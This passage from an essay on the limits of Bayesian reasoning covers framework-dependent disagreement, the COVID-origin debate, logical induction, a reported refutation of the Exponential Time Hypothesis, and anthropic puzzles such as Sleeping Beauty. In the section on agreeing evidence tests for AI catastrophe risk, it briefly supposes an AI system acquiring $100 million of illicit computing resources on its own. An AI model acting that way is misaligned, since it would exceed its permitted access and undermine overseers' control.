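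The author proves that reducing these errors requires longer programs. If the errors are weighted by a universal prior, each bit added to the program can at best halve the smallest possible error. To classify all futures correctly up to a given level of complexity, the program also needs information equivalent to knowing which of a huge number of programs will ever stop, and neither data nor computation can supply that. The author concludes that a reasoner must accept a definition that is crude, heavily dependent on its framework, or to some degree both.

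This conclusion is too strong for most purposes. The limit on errors is mild, since 20 extra bits, fewer than three characters of text, could lower the smallest possible error by a factor of about a million. The result about missing information concerns a program that must be right about every future up to some level of complexity, but estimating a probability to the nearest percent does not require that. A prior can also assign a probability to an event that no finite record could confirm, as it did for the statement that an endless sequence is periodic. The argument does not apply to statements that a finite simulation can settle, such as "No humans will be alive on January 1, 2100".

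Definitions can still explain part of a disagreement. Suppose two reasoners define catastrophe differently, and one gives it a probability of 0.90 while the other gives it 0.05. If the first reasoner's estimate falls to 0.60 when it uses the other's definition, then 0.30 of the 0.85 gap came from the definition and 0.55 from different beliefs about the world. The post gives a formula that divides disagreements in this way.

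### When the same evidence points both ways

Two frameworks may also disagree about whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers a probability. Suppose an AI system finds many unknown security flaws in widely used software. One person might conclude that AI is becoming capable faster than people can learn to control it and raise their estimate of the risk, while another might expect the news to persuade governments to regulate AI and lower theirs. The author calls this differential screening.

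The post treats the gap between two such frameworks as a random walk. Suppose the gap is 20 bits and each observation changes it by one bit. If every observation narrows the gap, agreement takes 20 observations. If a quarter of them widen it, agreement takes 40 on average, and if 49% do, it takes 1,000. If more than half widen it, the frameworks may never agree. The author does not measure the share of observations that widen the gap for AI or any other subject, so the model shows that lasting disagreement is possible but not how likely it is.

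The author suggests that rivals agree in advance on an observable event that must come before the catastrophe, and on how it would count as evidence. Suppose the event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own, and both sides give it an 80% probability within ten years if the high-risk models are right and 5% if the low-risk models are right. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 16, or 4 bits. If it doesn't, the evidence favors the low-risk models by a little over 2 bits. If five independent warning signs of this strength all occurred, they would supply 20 bits, enough to bring the two frameworks in the table into agreement. People could agree on such a test even if they disagreed completely about the probability of a catastrophe.

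### The origin of COVID-19

Several people have used Bayes's rule to analyze the origin of COVID-19, mostly using the same public evidence. The virus may have passed to people from an animal (zoonosis) or escaped from a laboratory. Many supporters of zoonosis think it happened at the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, a city that also has a major coronavirus laboratory.

Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayes's rule to public controversies. He offered to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, and Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, accepted the bet on the origin of COVID-19. The blogger Scott Alexander watched 15 hours of argument and describes the contest in *Practically-A-Book Review*. Both judges, Will van Treuren and Eric Stansifer, decided in favor of zoonosis, the view that the virus spread naturally from animals to people.

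The judges also made their own calculations, as did two viewers, Alexander and Daniel Filan. The table converts the final odds in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* into probabilities.

| Analyst | Final odds | Probability of a lab leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wilf | About 500 to 1 for a lab leak | 99.8% |
| Alexander | About 17 to 1 for zoonosis | 6% |
| Filan | About 25 to 1 for zoonosis | 4% |
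| Van Treuren | About 300 to 1 for zoonosis | 0.3% |
| Stansifer | About 1,300 to 1 for zoonosis | 0.08% |
| Miller | About 5 × 10^20 to 1 for zoonosis | Almost 0% |

Alexander thinks Miller was mocking the extreme numbers Wilf mentioned during the debate. Even without Miller's odds, the highest and lowest odds differ by a factor of more than 600,000.

The starting probabilities explain little of this. Rootclaim's older analysis, *What is the source of COVID 19 SARS CoV 2*, started with 78% for zoonosis and ended with 89% for an accidental escape of an engineered virus. Wilf and Miller also gave similar probabilities, 1.5% and 3%, that a natural pandemic of this kind would start in Wuhan.

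They disagreed mainly about the market. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed case was a vendor there, and that only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan were. He therefore gave a lab leak a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf replied that a crowded, wet and poorly ventilated market could turn a few scattered infections into a noticeable cluster. He cited a large outbreak in Beijing that began at a market with no suspect wildlife. Miller answered that frozen fish from abroad had probably brought the virus to that market.

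The physicist Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* shows how much the odds depend on this point. Alexander's odds of 17 to 1 for zoonosis include a combined factor of 2,200 for evidence about the market. Without that factor, his odds would be 130 to 1 for a lab leak. Weissman would give the cluster of cases at the market a factor of about 20. If that replaced the whole 2,200, the odds would be 6.5 to 1 for a lab leak.

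Alexander started with a factor of 10,000 for the first cases. He divided it by 4, because he thought the market provided only a quarter of the opportunities for zoonosis in Wuhan, and then by 5, partly because Wilf was so sure of the opposite view. His original calculation contained errors and gave zoonosis a probability of 99.999%, but he had planned to keep believing about 90%. Stansifer doubted that a Bayesian calculation was appropriate here, and van Treuren thought such calculations make reasoning easier to inspect but not more objective.

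In *Controversy over different estimates of covid origins probabilities* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman attributes the difficulty more to the likelihoods than to the priors. Analysts must choose which facts to count as data, and "lab leak" and "market origin" are composite hypotheses, each covering many stories. The likelihood of a composite hypothesis is an average over those stories, weighted by their probabilities.

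For example, suppose a leaked virus has a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market if every resident is equally likely to be the first known case, but a 1 in 20 chance if markets amplify outbreaks.

| Credence that markets amplify outbreaks | Chance that a leaked virus first appears at the market |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,670 |
| 10% | 1 in 196 |
| 50% | 1 in 40 |

Two reasoners could start with the same odds between a lab leak and zoonosis, see the same cases, and still assign likelihoods that differ by a factor of 40. The likelihoods depend on their prior beliefs about how outbreaks spread, so starting with the same odds does not guarantee that they reach the same answer.

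Wilf and Weissman both use DNA evidence to warn against extreme factors. The chance that an innocent person's DNA matches a sample may be one in a billion, but laboratories mix up samples far more often. Wilf applied this caution to the furin cleavage site, an unusual feature that helps the virus infect human cells. He said he could have put the chance of its evolving naturally at one in a million, but used 1 in 20 to allow for errors in his model. He complained that the judges had compared this cautious figure with Miller's unadjusted 1 in 10,000.

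But a reasoner can be too cautious. Alexander imagines a hundred reasons why the sun might not rise tomorrow. Someone only 99% sure that each is wrong would give the sunrise a probability of about 37%. Deciding how much to allow for errors in a model requires judging how often such models fail, and neither side of the debate had a reliable record of similar cases to base that judgment on.

Levin (2025), in *A Bayesian Assessment of the Origins of COVID-19*, even concludes that the pattern of cases around the market favors a lab leak. Levin multiplies factors of 2.3 for an outbreak in China, 20 for its start in Wuhan, 27 for the pattern of cases with no known link to the market, and 12 for the pattern among its vendors, and gets 14,900 to 1. According to *Three Bayesian estimates*, Levin gave odds of 100 million to 1 in an earlier presentation, while the biologist Michael Worobey put the chance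 that the market cluster was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000. Weissman agrees with Levin's conclusion but does not consider the models especially reliable.

Whether the Covid outbreak started at the Wuhan market is still disputed. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, notes that all 377 known cases in the Beijing outbreak were linked to a market there, but only 35 of the 155 early Wuhan cases that Worobey and colleagues studied were linked to the Wuhan market. Weissman infers that the virus was already spreading elsewhere in Wuhan. Worobey's team had argued that the outbreak started at the market because even the unlinked patients lived close to it. Weissman thinks investigators may have found those patients near the market because they looked hardest there.

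A superintelligence could settle some of these points. It would be less likely to make coding errors like those in a paper by Pekar and colleagues, which argued that the virus jumped from animals to humans twice. Weissman reports that correcting those errors lowered the paper's odds from 60:1 to 4.3:1. A superintelligence could also study many other outbreaks to estimate how often markets amplify them. But in January 2020, the Chinese government ordered anyone holding samples of the virus to destroy them or hand them over to designated institutions, and the World Health Organization never had access to patient samples from Wuhan. In 2025, the WHO called zoonosis the best-supported hypothesis but concluded that the origin would remain uncertain without more data.

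## Probabilities for mathematical statements

The third premise is that the posterior covers every statement, including mathematical ones such as "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7." The definition of π settles whether this statement is true, and anyone with enough time can work it out. Unlike samples of a virus, this evidence can't be destroyed. The probability axioms cover the statement but allow only a credence of 0 or 1, which doesn't help a reasoner that has yet to do the calculation.

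### Logical omniscience

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this digit to explain the problem. Suppose the digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because there is no possibility in which the first statement is true and the second false. A coherent reasoner's credence in a statement is never lower than its credence in something that implies it, so the reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the reasoner's credence that it is a 7 must be 0. The same argument applies to every theorem, so the ideal reasoner has to be logically omniscient. Good was already discussing this problem in 1950.

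The Dutch Book argument has the same consequence. A reasoner with a credence of 0.10 that the digit is a 7 will sell for $10 a bet that pays $100 if it is. If the buyer is a bookmaker who has calculated that the digit is a 7, the reasoner is certain to lose $90. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out that the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. It seems harsh to call the reasoner irrational for this, especially when the calculation could take longer than the age of the universe.

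Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two ways of being uncertain about what a computer will print. A reasoner may know the program but not the input, which depended on a coin toss. It then has to look at the coin, and Bayes's rule gives its new credence. Or it may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. Its credence should then change because it has thought for longer, although it has observed nothing new.

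Logical uncertainty also affects credences about the physical world. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity accounted for the difference, and physicists took this as strong evidence for the new theory. They already had the data on Mercury, and the new information was what the theory implied. A superintelligence's credence in a physical theory could likewise depend on which calculations it had finished.

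### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that the time needed to solve a logic puzzle called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Each puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets them all. With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices, and under ETH every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. The strong form, SETH, covers puzzles whose conditions can have more than three parts, and implies that no method for solving all of them is exponentially faster than trying every choice.

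In 2019, the complexity theorist Ryan Williams published estimates of how likely these and other conjectures were to be true. His list, which Seto reprints in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, also includes P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that can be checked quickly but not found quickly. *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports the same figure for P ≠ NP.

| Conjecture | Williams's estimate | Status in late 2026 |
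|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | 80% | Open |
| ETH | 70% | False |
| SETH | 25% | False |

SETH implies ETH, and ETH implies P ≠ NP, so the estimates are in the right order. Williams warned that the estimates were not rigorous and that the comparisons mattered more than the exact values.

The evidence at the time could be read as supporting or undermining ETH. Seto lists the fastest known methods for 3-SAT, whose running time fell from about 1.839ⁿ in 1979 to 1.307ⁿ in 2011. For 100 variables, that is a drop from about 3 × 10²⁶ steps to 4 × 10¹¹. Someone could infer that the base would keep falling towards 1, which would make ETH false. But every method on the list still took exponential time, which someone else could count as evidence for ETH.

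On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI models had refuted ETH, and SETH fell with it. Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. OpenAI's algorithm takes a number of steps whose main factor is 2 raised to a constant multiple of

n × log log n / √(log n)

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. OpenAI also published a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Other researchers soon found simpler arguments. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

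Nobody could have discovered this by timing programs. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are in base 2, the new algorithm's exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n, compared with about 0.39n for the 2011 method. The new algorithm would be faster only for puzzles with more than about 2^560 variables, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### Whether any earlier credence was correct

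An ideal reasoner would have had a credence of 0 in ETH in both 1999 and 2019. A person who was certain in 2019 that ETH was false would have matched the ideal reasoner, but only by luck if they had no algorithm to refute it. Seto believed that SETH was false and admitted that he had no real grounds for this, only a feeling. He was right, but this doesn't make his feeling a better guide than Williams's estimates.

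A single outcome provides some evidence about forecasters. Suppose one gave ETH a probability of 70% and another gave it 95%. The first then gave its refutation a probability of 30% and the second gave it 5%, so somebody who had trusted both equally should now favor the first by 6 to 1. But a third forecaster who guessed 5% for ETH would do better than either. To tell skill from luck, we would need many outcomes that don't depend on one another. The new algorithm refuted three conjectures on Williams's list: ETH, SETH and a variant of SETH to which he gave 15%. But these count for little more than one outcome, because refuting ETH refutes the other two.

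The meaning of 70% also depends on what other experts believed. In an interview in AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams called himself a prominent skeptic and said he felt vindicated, whereas Paturi was surprised. Researchers who built their work on ETH apparently considered someone a skeptic for giving a 30% chance that it was false.

The refutation also lowers the probability of P ≠ NP, by an amount that depends on the reasoner's earlier credences. If P = NP, a program can solve 3-SAT quickly, so ETH is false. Williams's 30% for "ETH is false" therefore includes his 20% for P = NP. Someone with these credences who learned only that ETH was false would raise their credence in P = NP to 20/30, or 67%. In a 2018 post on Computational Complexity, Fortnow called Williams's 20% "nearly 20% too high". Someone who started with 1% for P = NP and 30% for "ETH is false" would raise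 their credence in P = NP to only about 3%.

Besides learning that ETH was false, researchers saw the algorithm. Fortnow notes on the blog Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for other hard problems such as Traveling Salesman, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. If P = NP, a much faster algorithm exists, and a reasoner who thinks somebody would probably have found it by now should end up below 67%. How far below depends on how likely people are to find algorithms that exist, and there is no agreed figure for that.

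Mathematicians still need some way to weigh conjectures. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, argues that refusing to take a view until there is a proof discards useful evidence. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, thinks people update such judgments in a broadly Bayesian way. In his view, the judgments are less about whether a statement is true than about whether there is likely to be a reason for it. He links the two with a "no-miracle" principle that a surprising statement, if it is natural enough, will be true only if there is a reason for it. This explains how someone can have 70% credence in a statement that is necessarily true or necessarily false, but not why the credence should be 70% rather than 60%.

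### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for reasoners that have not yet worked out everything that follows from what they know. They imagine a market in which a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner sets the prices each day, and the price of a share is its credence in the statement, so a price of 70 cents for ETH would be a credence of 70%.

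Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The reasoner must assign probabilities to statements well before their proofs appear.

Traders test the prices. A trader is a strategy that decides each day how many shares to buy or sell, given the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time needed to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

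A trader's holdings on day n have a value under each way of making statements true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by that day. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

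Suppose a reasoner always charges 50 cents for a share that pays $1 if "1 + 1 = 2" is true, and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has paid $5 for shares that are now worth $10. It never risked more than $5, and it gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A logical inductor can't keep the price at 50 cents forever, because this trader would exploit it.

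A trader can also profit from statements that never pay out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B separately. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is published as proved, the shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining assignment of truth values. If the reasoner kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase without limit.

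This standard is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch Books. A bookmaker who knows one digit of π can win one bet against a logical inductor, but a trader could exploit the inductor only with an efficient method for winning repeatedly.

### How the reasoner sets its prices

The reasoner has to find prices at which the traders have nothing to gain. Traders' orders must change continuously with the price, so a trader that would buy a share at 20 cents and sell it at 80 would do neither at some price in between. The continuity requirement also helps with statements about the reasoner's own prices.

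With many traders and statements, the reasoner combines the traders into one large trader and looks for a list of prices that leaves that trader almost nothing to gain. The reasoner gives each trader a limited budget and includes more traders every day. A trader that profits from bad prices can then place larger orders and influence later prices more.

This resembles Solomonoff's method, with traders in place of programs that predict data. The traders' starting budgets act like prior weights, and someone has to choose them. However, a program can carry out the whole procedure, whereas no program can calculate Solomonoff's prior.

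The algorithm requires an enormous amount of computation. Searching through the possible lists of prices would be hopeless even for 100 statements priced in whole cents, because there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical. It also cannot focus its computation on the statements that a user cares about.

### What logical inductors learn

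The price of every statement converges, because otherwise a trader could exploit its endless swings by buying low and selling high. The limiting prices are also coherent, because a trader could exploit any lasting incoherence. This means that theorems have a price of 1, statements that can be disproved have a price of 0, and if two statements cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.

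Logical inductors can recognize patterns before they have proofs. Suppose a program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this, and each run takes far longer than the last. Finishing a run would prove the claim for that input. For large enough n, a logical inductor will be nearly certain by day n that the nth run prints one of these numbers, even if that run would take a million years. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy coming to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

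Logical inductors learn frequencies where there is no usable pattern. If no efficient method predicts certain very distant digits of π, a logical inductor's credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%. That credence is correct only for reasoners that cannot predict the digits, although it seems a good candidate for a correct probability. A reasoner with a faster method should give 0 or 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a form of calibration. Consider a list of statements that the axioms can prove or disprove, and pick out those with prices near 80 cents when their turn comes. If there are infinitely many of these, the proportion that are true either approaches a limit near 80% or keeps fluctuating but returns close to 80% again and again.

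In the second case, a reasoner can look terribly calibrated even though it had no way to do better. Suppose statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and for each group, one unpredictable digit of π determines whether its statements are all true or all false. A sensible reasoner would give each statement a credence of 50%. But each group is more than nine times as large as all the earlier ones combined, so at the end of every group, either over 90% of the statements so far are true or over 90% are false.

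All these results are about what happens eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if someone changes a logical inductor's prices on a finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. The criterion would therefore have allowed any credence in ETH on the day Williams published his estimates.

No program can calculate a deadline for every statement either, meaning a day by which its price will have risen above 50 cents if it is a theorem or fallen below 50 cents if it is refutable. With such a program, one could run the logical inductor until that day and use the price to separate theorems from refutable statements. Logicians have proved that no program can do this for all statements of arithmetic.

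Two logical inductors with the same axioms will therefore both converge to the ideal reasoner's credence, 0 or 1, in every statement that those axioms prove or refute. But they can disagree about any one of these statements for longer than any general formula could predict.

### Statements the axioms leave open

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a set of axioms is consistent, includes enough arithmetic and can be listed by a program, then some statements of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted from it. The best-known example in set theory is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it.

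Coherence allows even the ideal reasoner to have any credence from 0 to 1 inclusive in an undecidable statement, because the statement and its negation are both consistent with everything it has accepted. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's limiting credence in such a statement must be strictly between 0 and 1, with a larger guaranteed minimum distance from 0 and 1 for simpler statements.

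But the limit can differ from one logical inductor to another. Suppose the first reasoner's credence in an undecidable statement U approaches 1/2. Suppose also that its language has an extra statement C, with no meaning and no axioms about it, and that its credence in C approaches 1/2 independently of U. Each of the four combinations of U and C then has a limiting credence of 1/4. Conditioning the first reasoner on "U or C" gives a second reasoner and rules out the combination in which both are false. U is true in two of the remaining three combinations, so the second reasoner's credence in U approaches 2/3.

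Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a new axiom is still a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms. The new axiom "U or C" implies nothing about the original statements, because C could be true. A trader that trades only in those statements therefore faces the same possibilities as before. So the second reasoner meets the criterion for the original axioms as well as the first does, but their credences in U stay at 1/2 and 2/3 forever. With ten new statements like C, each with its own axiom, the second reasoner's credence would approach 99.9%.

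More axioms might settle U. Set theorists have proposed many additions to the standard axioms, some of which prove the continuum hypothesis and some of which refute it. Two superintelligences would need a reason to prefer one addition to another, which the logical induction criterion does not provide. Some philosophers of mathematics think the continuum hypothesis is true or false regardless of what we can prove. If so, a credence of 2/3 could be more accurate than 1/2. Others think there are several equally good notions of a set, in which case the hypothesis may have no single truth value to be uncertain about.

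The difficulty also arises for statements that almost everyone thinks have a definite truth value. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. A logical inductor that reasons from the Peano axioms becomes nearly certain that no proof of at most n characters leads to a contradiction, for larger and larger n. Yet its credence that no proof of any length leads to a contradiction stays below some number less than 1.

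We might want a reasoner to become certain of any statement about all whole numbers once it has seen every case succeed, a requirement the logician Haim Gaifman proposed in 1964. But Garrabrant and colleagues note that no computable method can meet this requirement and also have coherent credences in the limit. A real machine must therefore fail at least one of these two requirements, however long it runs.

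### Coherence for Boolean logic only

A reasoner could instead keep the ordinary probability axioms but apply them only to Boolean logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". The philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a version of this in 1983. The reasoner treats a statement such as ETH as a single unit, ignoring its mathematical content. Boolean logic does not determine whether that unit is true, so a credence of 70% is coherent. When the reasoner learns of a proof, it conditions on the proof like any other evidence, as in the calculation that raised the credence in P = NP to 67%.

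This explains how mathematicians can learn from proofs without giving up Bayes's rule, but it allows some very strange priors. A reasoner could have a credence of 0.9 that a certain digit of π is a 7 and 0.9 that it is an 8, until it learned that a digit can't be both. A reasoner with equal credence in every combination of truth values would learn nothing from a hundred true cases of a conjecture, just as its counterpart learned nothing from a hundred black ravens. So mathematics has the problem of the priors too. Until a proof settles a conjecture, two reasoners can give it 1% and 10% and both be coherent.

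Even Boolean coherence takes too much computation for a real machine. A coherent reasoner must give a credence of 0 to any list of conditions that no choice of true and false can satisfy, and identifying those lists is the kind of problem that ETH concerns. Exact credences also require counting the choices that satisfy a statement. With equal credence in every choice, "x or y or z" has a probability of 7/8, because seven of the eight choices satisfy it. With hundreds of variables, there are far too many choices to count one by one.

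Aaronson (2011) argues that studying how much computation such problems require bears on the philosophical problem of logical omniscience. OpenAI's algorithm can count solutions as well as tell whether one exists, so the refutation of ETH reduced the theoretical amount of computation needed for Boolean coherence on very large puzzles. But if P ≠ NP, no program can be both efficient and coherent about every Boolean statement. A superintelligence would then have to accept some incoherent credences even in the simplest part of logic.

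## Statements about the reasoner's own position and its own answers

More computation would bring a real machine closer to coherence about logic, but it would not settle a statement such as "Today is Monday." A complete history of the world doesn't specify which day is today, so a reasoner could know everything that ever happens and still not know where or when it is. To assign probabilities to such statements, it has to divide its credence among centered possibilities, each of which combines a possible history of the world with a particular individual and time. Dated statements like those in Scientist AI's dataset avoid words such as "today", but they don't help a copy of a program that can't tell which copy it is.

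### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) gives the best-known example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes? A program would face the same question if its operator restarted it from the same saved state, once after heads and twice after tails.

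The argument for 1/2 is that Beauty's credence in heads was 1/2 on Sunday, and she knew then that she would wake up, so waking gives her no new information about the coin.

The case for 1/3 often starts with repeating the experiment. In 1,000 runs, about 500 wakings follow heads and 1,000 follow tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. Elga also argues for 1/3 in a single run, where Beauty wakes knowing that it could be heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday.

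1. If Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails, she would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, because the two wakings feel the same. The two tails possibilities must therefore have equal credence.
2. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they don't need the result before then. If Beauty learned that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/2, as for any fair coin that nobody has tossed yet. The two Monday possibilities must therefore have equal credence too.
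3. All three possibilities are then equal, and each gets 1/3.

The philosopher David Lewis rejected the second step in 2001. He kept the probability of heads at 1/2 and gave each tails waking 1/4. Learning that it is Monday then rules out the Tuesday waking, which raises the probability of heads to 2/3. In *Sleeping beauty and self-location* (2007), Bostrom argues that Elga and Lewis are both mistaken and proposes a hybrid of their views.

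| View | Credence in heads on waking | After learning it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bostrom | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Each view has a drawback. Before a fair coin is tossed, Lewis's Beauty is 67% confident that it will land heads. Bostrom's Beauty appears to violate conditioning, although Bostrom denies that she does. Elga's Beauty knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will drop to 1/3 on Monday, even though she will have learned nothing that rules out a possible history and will not yet have taken the drug. A reasoner who only conditions never foresees a change like this. Elga explains the change by saying that Beauty's position in time has become relevant to the coin. On Sunday, she would have learned nothing about the toss from finding out the exact time, but once she has woken, finding out that it was Tuesday would prove tails.

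Measuring accuracy doesn't settle whether Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/3 or 1/2. A credence of 1/3 gives the lowest expected total squared error if we count the error at every waking, while 1/2 does if we count it once per toss. Both sides agree on how many wakings follow each result, but disagree about whether to count wakings or tosses.

### Two rules for counting observers

Cosmologists also have to reason about their own position. Bostrom (2002) points out in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* that the world is infinite according to the most favored cosmological theories. In a world that large, somebody makes almost every possible observation, if only because of a faulty instrument. Suppose one theory sets the temperature of empty space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and another sets it at 3.1. Both imply that someone somewhere measures 2.7, so the existence of such a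 measurement doesn't favor either theory. To compare them, a cosmologist needs the probability under each theory that *this* measurement would be 2.7.

One answer is the self-sampling assumption, under which reasoners should treat themselves as a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group of observers they might have been. Most observers measure 2.7 if the first theory is true and very few do if the second is, so measuring 2.7 strongly favors the first. This result is the main argument for the assumption.

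Under the self-indication assumption, reasoners should treat their own existence as evidence that many observers exist. In its usual form, they multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the number of observers it implies. Many of its supporters also reason as if they were randomly sampled from all observers, so the dispute is about whether to add this multiplication.

In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković use Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher to object to the extra step. In 2100, physicists have narrowed the theories of everything down to two, T1 and T2. The cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers if T1 is true and a trillion trillion trillion if T2 is true. Everything else about the theories is evenly balanced, so the physicists give them equal priors and prepare an experiment to decide between them. A philosopher tells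 them the experiment is unnecessary because T2 is already a trillion times as likely as T1.

Self-sampling alone leaves the odds even, provided a typical observer would see the same things under both theories. Self-indication multiplies the odds by 10^36 / 10^24, or 10^12, the philosopher's trillion. Suppose the experiment gives the wrong answer one time in a million, and it favors T1 every time the physicists run it.

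| Results in favor of T1 | Odds with self-sampling alone | Odds with self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Even | 10^12 to 1 for T2 |
| 1 | 10^6 to 1 for T1 | 10^6 to 1 for T2 |
| 2 | 10^12 to 1 for T1 | Even |
| 3 | 10^18 to 1 for T1 | 10^6 to 1 for T1 |

Both rules give each result the same likelihood ratio, so the two sets of odds always differ by a factor of a trillion. With enough experiments, the physicists will learn which theory is true, but not which rule they should have started with.

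A result for T1 would embarrass the philosopher, who gave it a chance of about one in a million. In a second version of the story, the philosopher bets $10,000 against $1,000 on the outcome, loses, and willingly accepts the same bet on a repeat of the experiment. Bostrom and Ćirković think this makes the philosopher look foolish. A defender can reply that if we count observers across the possible worlds, the rule misleads only about one in a trillion. A critic can count worlds instead and point out that the rule misleads everyone in half of them. This repeats the dispute over whether to count wakings or tosses, and we have only one world to observe.

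The physicist Ken Olum accepts the philosopher's conclusion when the priors are equal, but suggests that theories that describe larger universes may deserve lower priors. Bostrom and Ćirković answer that scientists prefer theories with fewer assumptions, not less matter. They also give a second version in which the two universes are the same size and differ only in how densely observers fill them, so a penalty on size would affect both theories equally.

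The main argument for self-indication is that it blocks the Doomsday argument. Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 200 trillion. By Bostrom and Ćirković's count, you are roughly the 70 billionth. With self-sampling alone, the chance of having your exact place in the birth order is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. That makes the small total 1,000 times as likely as the large one, so you should be 99.9% confident that only 200 billion humans will ever live. Self-indication first multiplies the odds of the large total by 1,000, so the two effects cancel exactly.

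*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every other rule leads to even stranger conclusions. One of its examples, also from Bostrom, concerns Adam, who is tired of hunting. He and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Suppose a deer does this on one morning in a thousand, and a child would lead to a total of two billion people. Adam's chance of being among the first two people is 1 if the deer comes and one in a billion if it doesn't. If he uses self-sampling alone, he should give odds of about a million to one that the deer is coming, although he knows that the chance is one in a thousand.

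Bostrom has defended Adam's confidence as reasonable for someone in such an unusual position. Others avoid the conclusion by leaving Adam's descendants out of his reference class, and Bostrom and Ćirković favor a theory in which the class can change with the reasoner's situation. But a superintelligence would then have to choose its own class by deciding whether it might have been a human, an earlier version of itself or one of its own copies, and it could not settle this by observation.

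*The Unpresumptuous Philosopher* points out that Elga's Beauty and Lewis's Beauty must both be extremely confident at some stage. Suppose tails leads to a trillion wakings instead of two. Elga's Beauty wakes up almost certain of tails and returns to 1/2 if she learns that this is her first waking. Lewis's Beauty wakes up at 1/2 and becomes almost certain of heads if she learns the same thing. Extreme confidence alone is therefore a poor reason to reject self-indication. Neither approach has been ruled out, so two superintelligences with the same physics could give T2 probabilities of 50% and almost 100% because their designers chose different rules.

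### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also affect what it predicts. Let q be the probability that a machine announces for an event, and let f(q) be the probability that the event happens if the machine announces q. The announcement is accurate only if

f(q) = q

A value of q that satisfies this equation is called a fixed point. Three examples show how many there can be.

Suppose a storm will flood a town unless the town closes its barrier, and the town closes it whenever the announced probability of a flood, q, is at least 50%. The town then floods only if q is below 50%, so f(q) is 1 for those values and 0 for the rest. No announcement is accurate, because f(q) never equals q.

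In a second town, a reservoir may run dry, and people save more water the higher the announced risk. If the machine announces a risk of q, the true risk is f(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. The two are equal only at 50%. A machine that ignored its own influence would announce 80%, and the true risk would fall to 32%.

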